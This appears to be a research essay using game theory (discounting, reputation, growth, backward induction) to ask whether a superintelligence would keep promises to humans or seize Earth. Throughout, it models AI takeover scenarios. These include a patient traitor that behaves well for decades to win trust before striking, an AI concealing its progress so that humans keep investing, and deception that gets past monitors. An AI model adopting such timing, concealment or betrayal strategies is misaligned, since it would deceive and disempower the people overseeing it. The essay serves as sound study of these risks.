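Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, applies similar reasoning to the whole planet, in reply to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that had enclosed the Sun to capture all its energy would have to give up that fraction to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for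 $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Being able to afford it easily does not give Arnault a reason to pay.

The inequality supports Yudkowsky on this point because it doesn't include the system's total wealth. The system gains by taking Earth's sunlight if the sunlight is worth more to it than what humans provide in return, however small a share of its wealth that sunlight is. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could use the sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with it.

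The principle of comparative advantage is a standard reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. A party that is better at everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. But as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, this guarantees a mutual gain only if the stronger party can neither force the weaker one to work nor take its resources. *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly notes that the theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with killing the other party and taking what it has.

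None of this proves that a would exceed c. A superintelligence with few machines of its own might get much more from willing human workers than from empty land. But Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system that valued human work could therefore keep the workers and still take nearly all the planet's energy, which would make it much like Thompson's monopolist.

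### When a longer future makes fighting pay

Economists who study war have found other conditions in which patience makes things worse. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, show that conflict can become more wasteful as the parties value the future more. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, model two sides that cannot make a binding agreement to disarm. They can share a prize in each period while both stay armed, or fight once, after which the winner keeps the whole prize for good.

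Suppose the prize is 100 per period, the sides are evenly matched, and each must spend 10 per period on arms until one wins. If they share the prize, each gets 40 per period. If fighting destroys a fifth of the first period's prize, each side can expect 30 in that period and 50 in every later one, when the winner no longer needs to arm. Fighting therefore gives each side 10 less now and 10 more in every later period. Both prefer to fight if their discount factor is above 0.5 and to share if it is below.

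Grim trigger cannot prevent this, because a side that has lost everything cannot punish the winner. McBride and Skaperdas also tested the prediction in a laboratory, where people chose between settling for a certain payoff and gambling on conflict. They chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a one-round game.

Powerless humans have no army, so a superintelligence would save little on defence by getting rid of them. But it might still have to watch them in case they built a rival superintelligence. Watching them would reduce c in every year of the bargain, so a seizure that ended the need to watch them would be worth more to a patient system than to an impatient one.

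Patience on the human side can also lead to conflict. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) studies bargaining in which one side will become stronger later. The rising side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The more the declining side cares about later periods, the more reason it has to fight. In Tingley's experiments, too, bargaining broke down more often when further rounds were more likely. Before the handover, humans are the declining side. If they care a lot about their descendants, they have more reason to switch the system off than to accept its promise.

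### Whether there is a reputation to lose

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that humans could not punish a broken promise or tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers. This implies that a superintelligence would have no reputation with humans to lose. If breaking a promise therefore leaves it no worse off in later periods, no discount factor below 1 makes the promise worth keeping.

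The paper compares the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the car works. But if the salesmen know that the buyer cannot tell, they will offer the broken cars. An honest salesman cannot win the sale by being honest, because dishonest salesmen make the same promises.

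The AI could offer humans tools for inspecting its intentions, but humans could not know whether the tools worked. The AI might also be sincere but wrong about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a young AI's promise to one made at age four, which most adults would not feel bound by. For the same reason, even an accurate measurement of the young AI's patience might reveal little about the superintelligence it became.

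Reputation with other superintelligences may not protect humans either. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would probably keep its promises only to partners that could tell whether it would. They describe research at their institute, MIRI, on programs that can read each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate even if they meet only once, so their cooperation doesn't depend on reputation. If superintelligences could inspect each other in a similar way, one that had betrayed humans might still find others willing to cooperate with it.

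The used-car argument is strongest when humans are deciding whether to sign an agreement. After a breach, they know what kind of system they are dealing with and can refuse to work for it. So the superintelligence loses nothing by breaking its promise only if it also has no use for anything humans could withhold.

Thompson disputes that. He argues that a superintelligence could benefit from human work even if it were better at every task, because it would have more valuable uses for its own computing power. If it could use that power for interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines, for example, it might gain more by leaving the zinc to humans.

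For this to work, the mining must use up something the superintelligence is short of. If it can build simple mining robots that need almost none of its best computing power, it has little reason to rely on people. Human work must also be worth more than everything else the system could do with the land and energy that people use, or c will be smaller than a. And people must actually refuse to work after a breach, even when refusing means going hungry. (How long human work would stay valuable is a separate problem.)

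Thompson also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But they may be willing to pay and still have nothing it wants, and if it could take the payment without giving anything in return, it would have no reason to accept the deal.

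### Betrayal after decades of good behaviour

Even if c is larger than a, patience makes it harder for humans to judge what kind of system they have. If c, G and p stay constant, a system that intends to break its promise gains nothing by waiting. Before the handover, though, these quantities change, because humans entrust the AI with more each year and its chances of a successful seizure rise as they come to depend on it.

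The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might behave well for a very long time. Because it would have no natural lifespan, decades of delay could matter little to it. It could use that time to win trust and become essential to power grids, finance, healthcare and government, until people could no longer resist effectively.

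Suppose an AI has one chance to seize power. Its chance of success is 50 per cent today and would be 99 per cent in 30 years. The prize is the same size either way. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a prize 30 years away is worth 23 per cent of the same prize today, so the AI strikes at once. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the later prize is worth 97 per cent as much, so the AI waits for the better odds. The break-even rate is about 2.3 per cent. Any income from cooperating in the meantime would make waiting more attractive.

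For 30 years, the patient AI behaves exactly like one that will always keep its promises. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI is a genuine promise-keeper, a 25 per cent chance that it is a patient traitor and a 25 per cent chance that it is an impatient one that would betray them early. Once it has passed the point at which an impatient traitor would have acted, the chance that it is a promise-keeper rises to two in three. Further good behaviour leaves that figure unchanged until the patient traitor has a reason to act. (The results on reputation described earlier allow faster learning because they count occasions on which people thought the promise-keeping action unlikely.)

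In models of human advisers, too, a period of trust-building typically comes before exploitation, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note in their study of how intelligence agencies manage their sources. A double agent, for instance, can mislead an enemy only once the enemy believes him, so it makes sense for him to report accurately until there is something important to lie about.

In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) models when a government should use up a resource of this kind. He warns that leaders may be too confident in their predictions about opponents just when the stakes become large. He also suggests that better observation technology may create more opportunities for deception. If so, monitoring an AI more closely would not guarantee that humans avoid surprise, particularly if the AI knows what its monitors can see.

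A good record is therefore evidence only about temptations similar to those the system has already resisted. An AI that has kept a thousand small promises has shown that it will not give up its future prospects for a small gain, but a patient traitor would also have kept them. Stronger evidence would be the AI keeping a promise when it believed it could get away with a large seizure and did not expect a better chance later. The handover creates a larger temptation than any before it, and by then humans can no longer respond to what they learn.

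This complicates Thompson's warning about myopic AIs. While humans can still switch a system off, an impatient traitor is easier to deal with because it is likely to reveal itself by striking too soon. After the handover, a myopic system has little reason to spare anyone, while a patient one may have a reason if human cooperation is worth more to it than the land. A developer who makes AIs more patient to protect people after the handover also makes any hidden traitors harder to catch before it.

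## How growth changes the patience required

The thresholds so far assume that c, G and p never change. Thompson makes the same assumption in his repeated models, where taxing people brings in the same amount every year. But a superintelligence would probably transform the economy, so the human contribution and the gain from seizing human property could change a lot within a decade. Growth can make the bargain safer or more fragile, depending on what grows.

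### A growing human contribution

Suppose the cooperation flow grows at a rate γ per period, the one-time gain stays fixed, and the system gets nothing from humans after a breach. Next period's flow is then (1 + γ)c, which is worth δ(1 + γ)c today, and each later payment is worth δ(1 + γ) times the one before. The whole series adds up to c/(1 − δ(1 + γ)), which is at least as large as G when

δ ≥ (1 − c/G)/(1 + γ).

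(If δ(1 + γ) is 1 or more, the series has no finite total, and keeping the promise is worth more than any fixed prize.)

Growth in the human contribution therefore allows the bargain to hold with a less patient superintelligence. If the annual flow is 1 per cent of G and doesn't grow, the bargain holds at discount rates up to about 1 per cent. If the flow grows at 3 per cent a year, the limit rises to about 4 per cent. The highest tolerable rate is roughly γ + c/G, where γ is the flow's growth rate and c is its initial annual value, so the growth of a small flow can matter more than its size. For example, a flow that starts at only 0.1 per cent of G and grows at 3 per cent a year raises the limit to about 3.1 per cent.

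In this case, the bargain is weakest at the start because c/G rises every year. If the human contribution shrinks instead, γ is negative and the threshold goes up.

### A prize that grows faster

Human property can grow too. Suppose G starts at 1,000 and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the cooperation flow stays at 50 a year. For a system that discounts at 5 per cent, keeping the promise for ever is worth 1,050, so it has no reason to seize the 1,000. After two years G has grown to 1,061, and breaking the promise is worth more than keeping it for ever.

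The system still does better to wait, though, because the prize is growing. Each year of waiting earns it 50 but delays the prize, which grows at 3 per cent and is discounted at 5 per cent, so the system loses about 1.9 per cent of the prize's value. That loss exceeds 50 once the prize has grown from 1,000 to more than 2,625, which takes ln(2.625)/ln(1.03), or about 32.6 years. The system therefore keeps its promise for 32 years and breaks it in year 33.

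If g is the growth rate of G, the system breaks the bargain in the first period in which

c/G < 1 − δ(1 + g).

The right side is roughly the discount rate minus g. A system that discounts at 2 per cent never reaches that point while the prize grows at 3 per cent, so it waits. If the growth stops after 50 years, the prize is 4,384 and the flow is only 1.1 per cent of it. The system then seizes everything, while one that discounts at 1 per cent still keeps its promises.

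A prize can also be large for a short time. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that keep prices high without a binding agreement. Each firm knows that if it undercuts the others, they will all compete fiercely from then on. The firms observe demand before they set their prices, and a boom this year does not make one next year more likely.

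During a boom, a firm that slightly undercuts the others captures an unusually large market. But its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depends on average demand and so stays the same. Above some level of demand, the gain from cheating exceeds the punishment. The firms can still collude if they all lower their prices during the boom, which leaves less for a cheat to gain. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), an earlier version of the article, cites price wars in the railroad and car industries that broke out when demand was high. It also finds that cement prices tended to fall during booms.

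Suppose a superintelligence discounts at 0.5 per cent a year and gets 10 a year from humans as long as it keeps its bargain with them. The bargain is worth about 2,010 to it, so it won't break the bargain to seize 1,000. But if humans gather a stockpile that raises the prize to 2,500, even for a single year, it will break the bargain that year. Powerless humans can prevent this by not building a stockpile, since they can't hide one.

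Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, model demand that rises and falls in a predictable cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest during booms, but firms find it hardest to cooperate during recessions, because they have less future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Similarly, a bargain with a given c and G is safer early in a long period when the human contribution is growing than near the end of that period.

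### Starting small

Since a growing future encourages cooperation, humans might try to make the stakes rise. Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who choose the stakes of their relationship together but decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows at first whether the other is trustworthy. They start with low stakes and raise them over time, so a partner who was always going to cheat may do so while there is little to take.

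Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), shows that trustworthy partners can establish cooperation this way however pessimistic they are at the start. In the best arrangements, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. A research summary on Grantome, a grants database, gives arms-reduction treaties as an example. Countries usually agree to disarm in phases, because a country that disarmed all at once would be in serious trouble if the other side cheated.

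The early stages must have enough at stake to be informative, because someone who gives up almost nothing by cooperating reveals almost nothing about themselves. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) ran an experiment in which pairs of strangers played two rounds and could either keep some tokens or give their partner three times as many. In earlier experiments, pairs had earned the most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. When players could choose the split themselves, they moved towards a similar one, and they earned more than players who were assigned the same split.

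Rising stakes can also lead a system whose impatience is already known to keep a bargain it would otherwise break. If c and G grow at the same rate, c/G stays constant and the growth-adjusted threshold applies every year. With constant stakes, a system that discounts at 5 per cent would break a bargain that brings in 1 per cent of G a year, but it keeps the bargain if the stakes go on growing by about 4 per cent a year.

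But the stakes can't grow forever. Unless the bargain would also hold with constant stakes, the system breaks its promise when they stop growing, with more to seize than at any earlier time. If the stakes grow faster than its discount rate, such a system waits until the last stage to break its promise, like the patient traitor described earlier. A gradual handover therefore cannot make the final stage safe by itself.

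### Resources that can be put to work

A system with no pure time preference can still prefer to get resources sooner. Suppose a superintelligence wants the largest possible stock of resources at some distant date and doesn't care how long it has to wait. Its resources grow at the reinvestment return, ρ, because it can use machines and energy to build more machines and collect more energy. A unit that arrives a year from now has one year less to grow, so it adds only 1/(1 + ρ) as much to the final stock as a unit that arrives today. The system therefore discounts the resources it receives before that date at the rate ρ.

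If the final date is n periods away, breaking the bargain now adds G(1 + ρ)ⁿ to the final stock. (This already includes everything the system earns from what it seized, so p is zero.) Keeping the bargain adds c(1 + ρ)ⁿ from the first payment, c(1 + γ)(1 + ρ)ⁿ⁻¹ from the second, and so on. Each term is (1 + γ)/(1 + ρ) times the one before. If ρ is larger than γ and the date is far enough away, the total approaches

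c(1 + ρ)ⁿ × (1 + ρ)/(ρ − γ).

Dividing both totals by (1 + ρ)ⁿ shows that keeping the bargain pays when

c/G ≥ (ρ − γ)/(1 + ρ).

| Reinvestment return (ρ) | Growth of the human contribution (γ) | Smallest annual flow that keeps the bargain, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0 | 4.8 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 23 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
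| 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 5 per cent |

When the superintelligence's own resources double every year, a constant human contribution must be worth half of everything humans own each year. If the contribution grows by 90 per cent a year, it can start at 5 per cent. If it grows at least as fast as the superintelligence's own economy (γ ≥ ρ), any positive contribution is eventually enough.

Pure time preference doesn't appear in this condition. A system that would rather have its final stock sooner discounts both totals by the same factor, so the factor cancels. Time preference matters only if the system's discount rate is higher than ρ, because it would then rather use resources at once than invest them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life doesn't make a system value a delayed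 gain more highly if it could have invested the resources in the meantime.

A hazard adds to the effect. If the system keeps what it has when the relationship ends, the effective discount factor is

(1 − h)(1 + γ)/(1 + ρ),

and the bargain holds when this is at least 1 − c/G. With a return of 5 per cent, growth of 3 per cent and a hazard of 0.5 per cent, the annual flow must be at least 2.4 per cent of G.

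Growth can also make a bargain no longer worth keeping. The superintelligence in the opening example promised humans a tenth of whatever wealth it created elsewhere. Suppose human cooperation is worth 20 in the first year and grows at 2 per cent a year, while the promised tenth costs the system 5 in the first year and grows with its economy. If that economy grows at 5 per cent a year, the payment exceeds the value of human cooperation after 48 years. If the economy doubles every year, this happens within three years. From then on c is negative, and no amount of patience makes the promise worth keeping. A promise of a fixed amount would be much easier to keep, though humans would get a shrinking share.

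### Goals with diminishing returns

The reinvestment argument assumes that every extra unit is equally useful. This fits a system that wants as many paperclips as possible, because the billionth paperclip counts as much as the first. Other goals have diminishing returns. A system that wants to protect itself gains more from its first layer of defences than from its hundredth. Returns also diminish for any system that wants to make some outcome as likely as possible, because a probability cannot rise above 1.

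Economists use the Ramsey rule for such cases. It takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save. The rule is

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth,

where growth is the rate at which the agent's use of resources increases, and η measures how quickly extra resources lose their value. If η is 1, an extra unit is worth half as much to an agent that uses twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. With no pure time preference and 3 per cent growth, the discount rate is 3 per cent in the first case and about 6 per cent in the second. The rule is an approximation for low growth rates. If the agent's use of resources doubles in a year, the exact rates are 100 and 300 per cent.

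A superintelligence with diminishing returns discounts future human contributions because it expects to be richer when they arrive. If it can choose how much to save, its discount rate (the Ramsey rate) tends towards ρ. While this rate is below ρ, the superintelligence gains by saving more. Saving more makes its use of resources grow faster, which raises the Ramsey rate until it equals ρ.

Diminishing returns can still protect humans if the prize is large compared with what the system already has. Suppose η is 1 and a seizure would multiply the system's resources by ten, adding nine units for each one it had. If every added unit were worth as much as the first small addition, those nine units would be worth 9. With diminishing returns they are worth only ln(10), or about 2.3, which is about three-quarters less. But if the system is already far richer than humans, the whole prize is a small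 addition, so diminishing returns barely reduce its value.

### How high the return might be

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry holds. If robots replace workers, the economy can produce every input it needs, including more robots. Binder finds that output could then double roughly once a year using 2017 production methods.

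This corresponds to a ρ of about 100 per cent. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the calculation, calls this the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. An economy that reinvested only half would double every 20 months, according to Binder. Its machines would be just as productive, but people would consume the other half of the output. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years, which gives a ρ of about 41 per cent.

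*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much simpler example with a similar pace of growth. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, their number doubles about every two and a half years.

Most economists expect much less. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares growth scenarios based on several forecasts. One based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu adds only 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. In another, based on work by Korinek and Suh, growth rises over 20 years from about 2 per cent a year to 18 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects 30 per cent or more. These figures may understate the return on resources that a superintelligence reinvests, because they are growth rates for whole economies, and people consume most of what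 today's economies produce.

Acemoglu's estimate is also of limited use here because, as Binder points out, it essentially assumes that AI stays at its 2023 level for ten years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes the more relevant objection that forecasts of explosive growth depend on output rising at least in proportion to capital. If output rises even slightly less than proportionally, returns diminish and the explosion eventually ends.

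How soon it ends depends on the size of the shortfall. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to the power α. If α is 0.9, ten doublings of capital cut the return on further investment by half, so a return of 100 per cent would still be about 50 per cent after a thousandfold expansion. If α is 0.5, the same expansion cuts the return to about 3 per cent. (Both figures ignore wear and tear.)

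Binder argues that natural resources would not slow growth much at first, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. He also considers tasks that machines might be unable to do. If humans still had to do one task in 20, people freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. After that, human work would limit the whole economy, so the value of that work might keep pace with ρ. Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

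Nobody has measured ρ directly, because no self-reproducing economy exists. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. But human workers and ordinary suppliers make these robots, so the doubling time measures the growth of a small new industry, not how fast robots could reproduce themselves.

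Binder's calculation is the most detailed of these estimates, but it assumes that AI can do all the work. That is reasonable for a superintelligence, though his model shows that total output would take several years to double at first because there are so few robots and machine tools. If ρ eventually lies between 41 and 100 per cent, a constant human contribution must be worth between 29 and 50 per cent of G each year. A contribution that starts at 1 per cent of G must grow by at least 40 per cent a year if ρ is 41 per cent, and by at least 98 per cent a year if ρ is 100 per cent.

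### When growth ends

Returns this high cannot last long. An economy that used all the sunlight that reaches Earth and doubled every year would need the Sun's entire output after 31 years. It could then grow only by reaching other stars, which takes far longer.

As growth slows, ρ falls and the bargain gets easier to keep. With a constant human contribution, the smallest flow that suffices is ρ/(1 + ρ) of G, which is about 1 per cent when ρ is 1 per cent and about a millionth when ρ is a millionth. When ρ reaches zero, any positive flow is enough for a system that has no pure time preference, faces no hazard and has a long enough future. For other systems, the basic threshold applies again, because the investment return no longer exceeds their own impatience.

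Humans would have to survive the period of rapid growth to benefit from this. The reinvestment argument assumes that growth continues until the date the system cares about. If growth stops earlier, at a ceiling the system would reach anyway, seizing human property only gets it there sooner. A system that foresees this may therefore have a reason to spare humans while growth lasts.

Suppose the system owns 100 times as much as humans do and its resources double every year. Taking everything humans own would put it about five days ahead. If it cares about its total production over all time, it would gain five days of production at the ceiling. Human cooperation worth a billionth of its production at the ceiling would make up for giving up that gain in about 14 million years. A system with no pure time preference that expected to last much longer than that would keep its promise even during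 the boom, provided that human cooperation was worth more to it than the land and energy humans used. The calculation changes if a rival is heading for the same stars, because the system could permanently lose resources to the rival by arriving five days later.

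## What happens when humans' usefulness has a foreseeable end

Human work may become less valuable as machines learn to do it. Once it is worthless, the superintelligence loses nothing if humans refuse to cooperate, so it gains nothing by keeping its promises to them. If both sides can see roughly when that will happen, cooperation can break down long before then.

Suppose a smaller bargain covers only work and wages and lasts exactly three years. Each year humans decide whether to work for the superintelligence, and it then decides whether to pay them. A year's work is worth 10 to it and the wage costs it 4, while working leaves humans worse off by 2 before wages. If humans work and it pays, it gains 6 and they gain 2. If they work and it doesn't pay, it gains 10 and they lose 2. If they don't work, nobody gains anything.

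Backward induction solves this game from the last year to the first. In year three, the superintelligence saves 4 by withholding the wage and loses nothing, because there is no fourth year in which humans could refuse to work. Humans know this, so they don't work in year three. In year two, the superintelligence knows that humans won't work next year whether or not it pays them now, so it has no reason to pay, and humans don't work in year two either. The same reasoning applies to year one. Both sides therefore miss the gains from three years of work and wages, which would have been 18 for the superintelligence and 6 for humans.

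Patience makes no difference when the bargain has a known last year. If the system got 6 a year for keeping its promises (c), 10 in the year it broke them (G) and nothing in each later year (p), a discount factor of at least 0.4 would be enough in a bargain with no last year. With a known last year, even a factor of 1 is too low, because nothing the system does now can change what happens later. Extending the bargain to 3,000 years wouldn't change this result, because it would only add steps to the same argument.

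The economist Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published in a journal in 1978) gives the best-known example of how hard this is to believe. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each earns nothing.

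A chain that fought the first three rivals and so frightened off the other 17 would earn 85, compared with 40 for sharing every market. But in the last town the chain has no one left to frighten, so it shares. The 19th rival can work this out, as can every rival before it, so all 20 open shops. Trockel (1986) observes that the crucial point in the debate that followed was whether such threats are credible.

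Selten didn't expect well-informed people to behave like this, which he attributed to the limits of human rationality. In laboratory games, people often cooperate until shortly before a known last round. A superintelligence could presumably follow an argument back through 20 steps easily. If it dealt with 20 human communities one after another, and everyone knew there were only 20, it would have no reputational reason to keep even its first promise.

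### How cooperation can survive a last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation only if the last round has a single equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves that if there is more than one, players in a long enough game can, under weak conditions, get average payoffs close to any that a single round allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) restates the result for players who discount the future. Patience matters again in this version, because the discount factor must be high enough as well as the game long enough.

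Suppose that in the last year the two sides can settle into either trust, worth 3 to each, or distrust, worth 1 to each, and that neither gains by departing alone from whichever they both expect. They can then plan to end in trust if everyone has behaved well, and in distrust if anyone has cheated. A player who cheats the year before gets 2 less in the last year, so a patient player won't cheat for a gain of just under 2. If the last ten years all work this way, a patient player won't cheat just before them for a gain of just under 20.

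This is little help to humans whose work is about to become worthless. Once their work is worthless, the superintelligence does equally well whether or not they trust it, so they can't reward or punish it by choosing between the two endings.

Even while the endings differ, the two sides may not carry out the worse one after a breach, because both would gain by forgetting the breach and ending in trust. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) shows that the possibility of such renegotiation narrows what players can achieve. As the game gets longer, the payoffs that survive renegotiation shrink to either a single point or a connected set of efficient outcomes.

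A small doubt about the other player can also restore cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues consider players who think the other might follow a fixed cooperative rule, such as tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move). A selfish player can then gain by acting as if it followed the rule, because this keeps the other side cooperating. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) describes this kind of uncertainty as the most successful way to reconcile the chain-store paradox with how people seem to behave.

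The bargain over work and wages shows how this can happen. Suppose people think there is one chance in 1,000 that the superintelligence always pays. They consider each year separately and work if they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance of being paid. A selfish system never pays in the last year, so people work that year only if they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the system is the kind that always pays.

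A year earlier, 25 per cent confidence is enough, because a selfish system will sometimes pay in the hope of another year's work. Seeing it pay can double people's confidence. The confidence they need halves with each further year from the end. With ten years left, they need one in 1,024, slightly less than they had from the start.

People therefore work, and even a selfish system pays every wage, until about ten years before the end, whether the bargain lasts 30 years or 3,000. This requires the selfish system to have a discount factor of at least 0.4, the same threshold as in the endless game. But the doubt only postpones the breach, which is tolerable if people lose a few years' wages at the end of a long bargain but not if they lose the Earth.

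### A last date and a constant chance of ending

Rasmusen distinguishes a game that will end at some unknown time before a fixed date from one that has the same chance of ending in every round. In the first, the maximum time remaining shrinks to zero, so backward induction applies. In the second, the future looks the same however long the game has lasted.

Suppose a bargain has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. It lasts 100 years on average, and if it survives for 500 years, the two sides can still expect another 100. No round is certain to be the last, so the hazard only lowers the effective discount factor. Now suppose a rule also requires the bargain to end by year 10,000. The chance that it lasts that long is far below one in a billion billion, but perfectly rational players can reason backwards from year 10,000 because it would be the last round.

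In Rasmusen's examples, the game ends for everyone. The end of human usefulness is different because only what humans provide comes to an end. After the last useful human job disappears, the Earth is still there for the superintelligence to seize.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that machines make human work worthless. This gives the superintelligence no reason to strike before that happens, because it can still seize everything afterwards. It also gives the superintelligence no reason to spare humans once their work is worthless. If their work is valuable enough to protect them until then, the protection lasts 50 years on average.

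### When humans cannot act first

In the three-year example, cooperation breaks down partly because humans act on what they foresee. They refuse to work in year three, so the superintelligence has no reason to pay them in year two. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides can attack, because each wants to strike first.

Powerless humans cannot strike first. If they also keep working until the superintelligence breaks its promise, it can choose the best moment to break it without worrying about what they will do beforehand. Economists call this a stopping problem. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) argues that players should treat any finite game with complete and perfect information as a one-player decision problem, assigning a probability to each later move and working backwards. A game in which only one side can act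 is literally a one-player problem.

Let c(t) be the cooperation flow in year t. Suppose it falls over time, while G stays constant and p is zero. As with the growing prize described earlier, the system weighs another year's flow against the cost of delaying the seizure by a year. That cost is (1 − δ)G, so waiting is worthwhile when

c(t) ≥ (1 − δ)G.

Because the flow only falls, once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never is again. The system therefore keeps the bargain until the first year the condition fails, and then breaks it.

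Suppose c starts at 1 and halves every ten years, while G is 100. With a discount factor of 0.999 a year, delaying G by a year reduces its present value by 0.1. c falls to that level after 10 × log₂(10) years, or about 33. With a discount factor of 0.999999, the reduction is 0.0001, and c reaches that level after 10 × log₂(10,000) years, or about 133. Reducing the system's impatience by a factor of a thousand therefore gives humans about one more century.

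| Discount factor (per year) | Cost of a year's delay | Years until breach if c halves every 2 years | If c halves every 10 years | If c halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 7 | 33 | 166 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 13 | 66 | 332 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001 | 20 | 100 | 498 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 27 | 133 | 664 |

Halving the system's impatience delays the breach only by the time c takes to halve. How fast humans lose their usefulness can therefore matter more than a huge difference in patience. A system with a discount factor of 0.999 keeps the bargain longer when c halves every 50 years than a system with a factor of 0.999999 does when c halves every 10 years.

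The basic threshold formula is misleading here because it compares only keeping the promise forever with breaking it at once. A patient system can do better than either by keeping the promise for a while and breaking it later. If c halves every ten years, the future flow adds up to only about 15 even without discounting, so no system would choose keeping the promise forever over the 100 it gets from breaking it at once.

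Small changes in the assumptions can also eliminate the extra century. Suppose the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing its opportunity to seize anything, perhaps because a rival replaces it. Even the more patient system then loses about 0.1 a year in expectation by waiting, so it too breaks the bargain after about 33 years. Income from seized land has a similar effect. When p is positive, the condition becomes c(t) ≥ (1 − δ)G + δp. If the land would yield 0.1 a year, even an almost perfectly patient system waits no more than about 33 years.

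### When humans see the breach coming

The stopping rule assumes that humans accept the bargain and keep working. If they can predict the breach, they may do neither.

Suppose humans would receive 1 a year forever without the bargain. With it, they would receive 2 a year until the breach and nothing afterwards. If they discount at 2 per cent a year, refusing is worth 50 to them. A bargain that lasts 33 years is worth about 48, so they would refuse it. One that lasts 133 years is worth about 93, so they would accept it from the more patient system.

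If humans discount the future at only 0.5 per cent, perhaps because they care about their descendants, refusing is worth 200 to them and the longer bargain about 194. They would turn down both systems, and neither would get anything from them. A superintelligence might therefore gain by binding itself to wait longer, if it could.

After the handover, people can no longer refuse, but they can still hold back effort. People paid daily have little reason to quit early, because they risk only a day's pay. But few people would take on work that takes years to reward them, such as planting an orchard or training for ten years, if they expected to lose everything in five.

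Suppose humans stop making such investments five years before they expect a seizure, and this halves their contribution. With a discount factor of 0.999, they first expect the seizure after 33 years, so they plan to stop investing after 28. But half their contribution is then worth less than 0.1 a year, so the system would seize everything after 28 years. Because they foresee this, they stop investing after 23 years, and the system seizes everything then.

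The unravelling stops at year 23, because before then even half the human contribution is worth more than what the superintelligence loses by delaying the seizure. If people stopped work altogether five years before the seizure they expected, nothing would stop the unravelling, and the bargain would fail on its first day.

The superintelligence therefore has a reason to hide how quickly its machines are improving. People who think they will be useful for another century will keep investing, which makes the bargain more valuable to the superintelligence until it breaks its promise.

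### Whether human usefulness has to end

Salib and Goldstein argue that human usefulness may have no foreseeable end. Their model needs this, because its 1,667 exchanges support peace only if nobody knows which will be the last. They apply the same reasoning when they argue that humans cannot credibly promise to leave AIs switched on. If AIs expect a final round in which humans would rather attack, they cannot rely on the promise in earlier rounds either.

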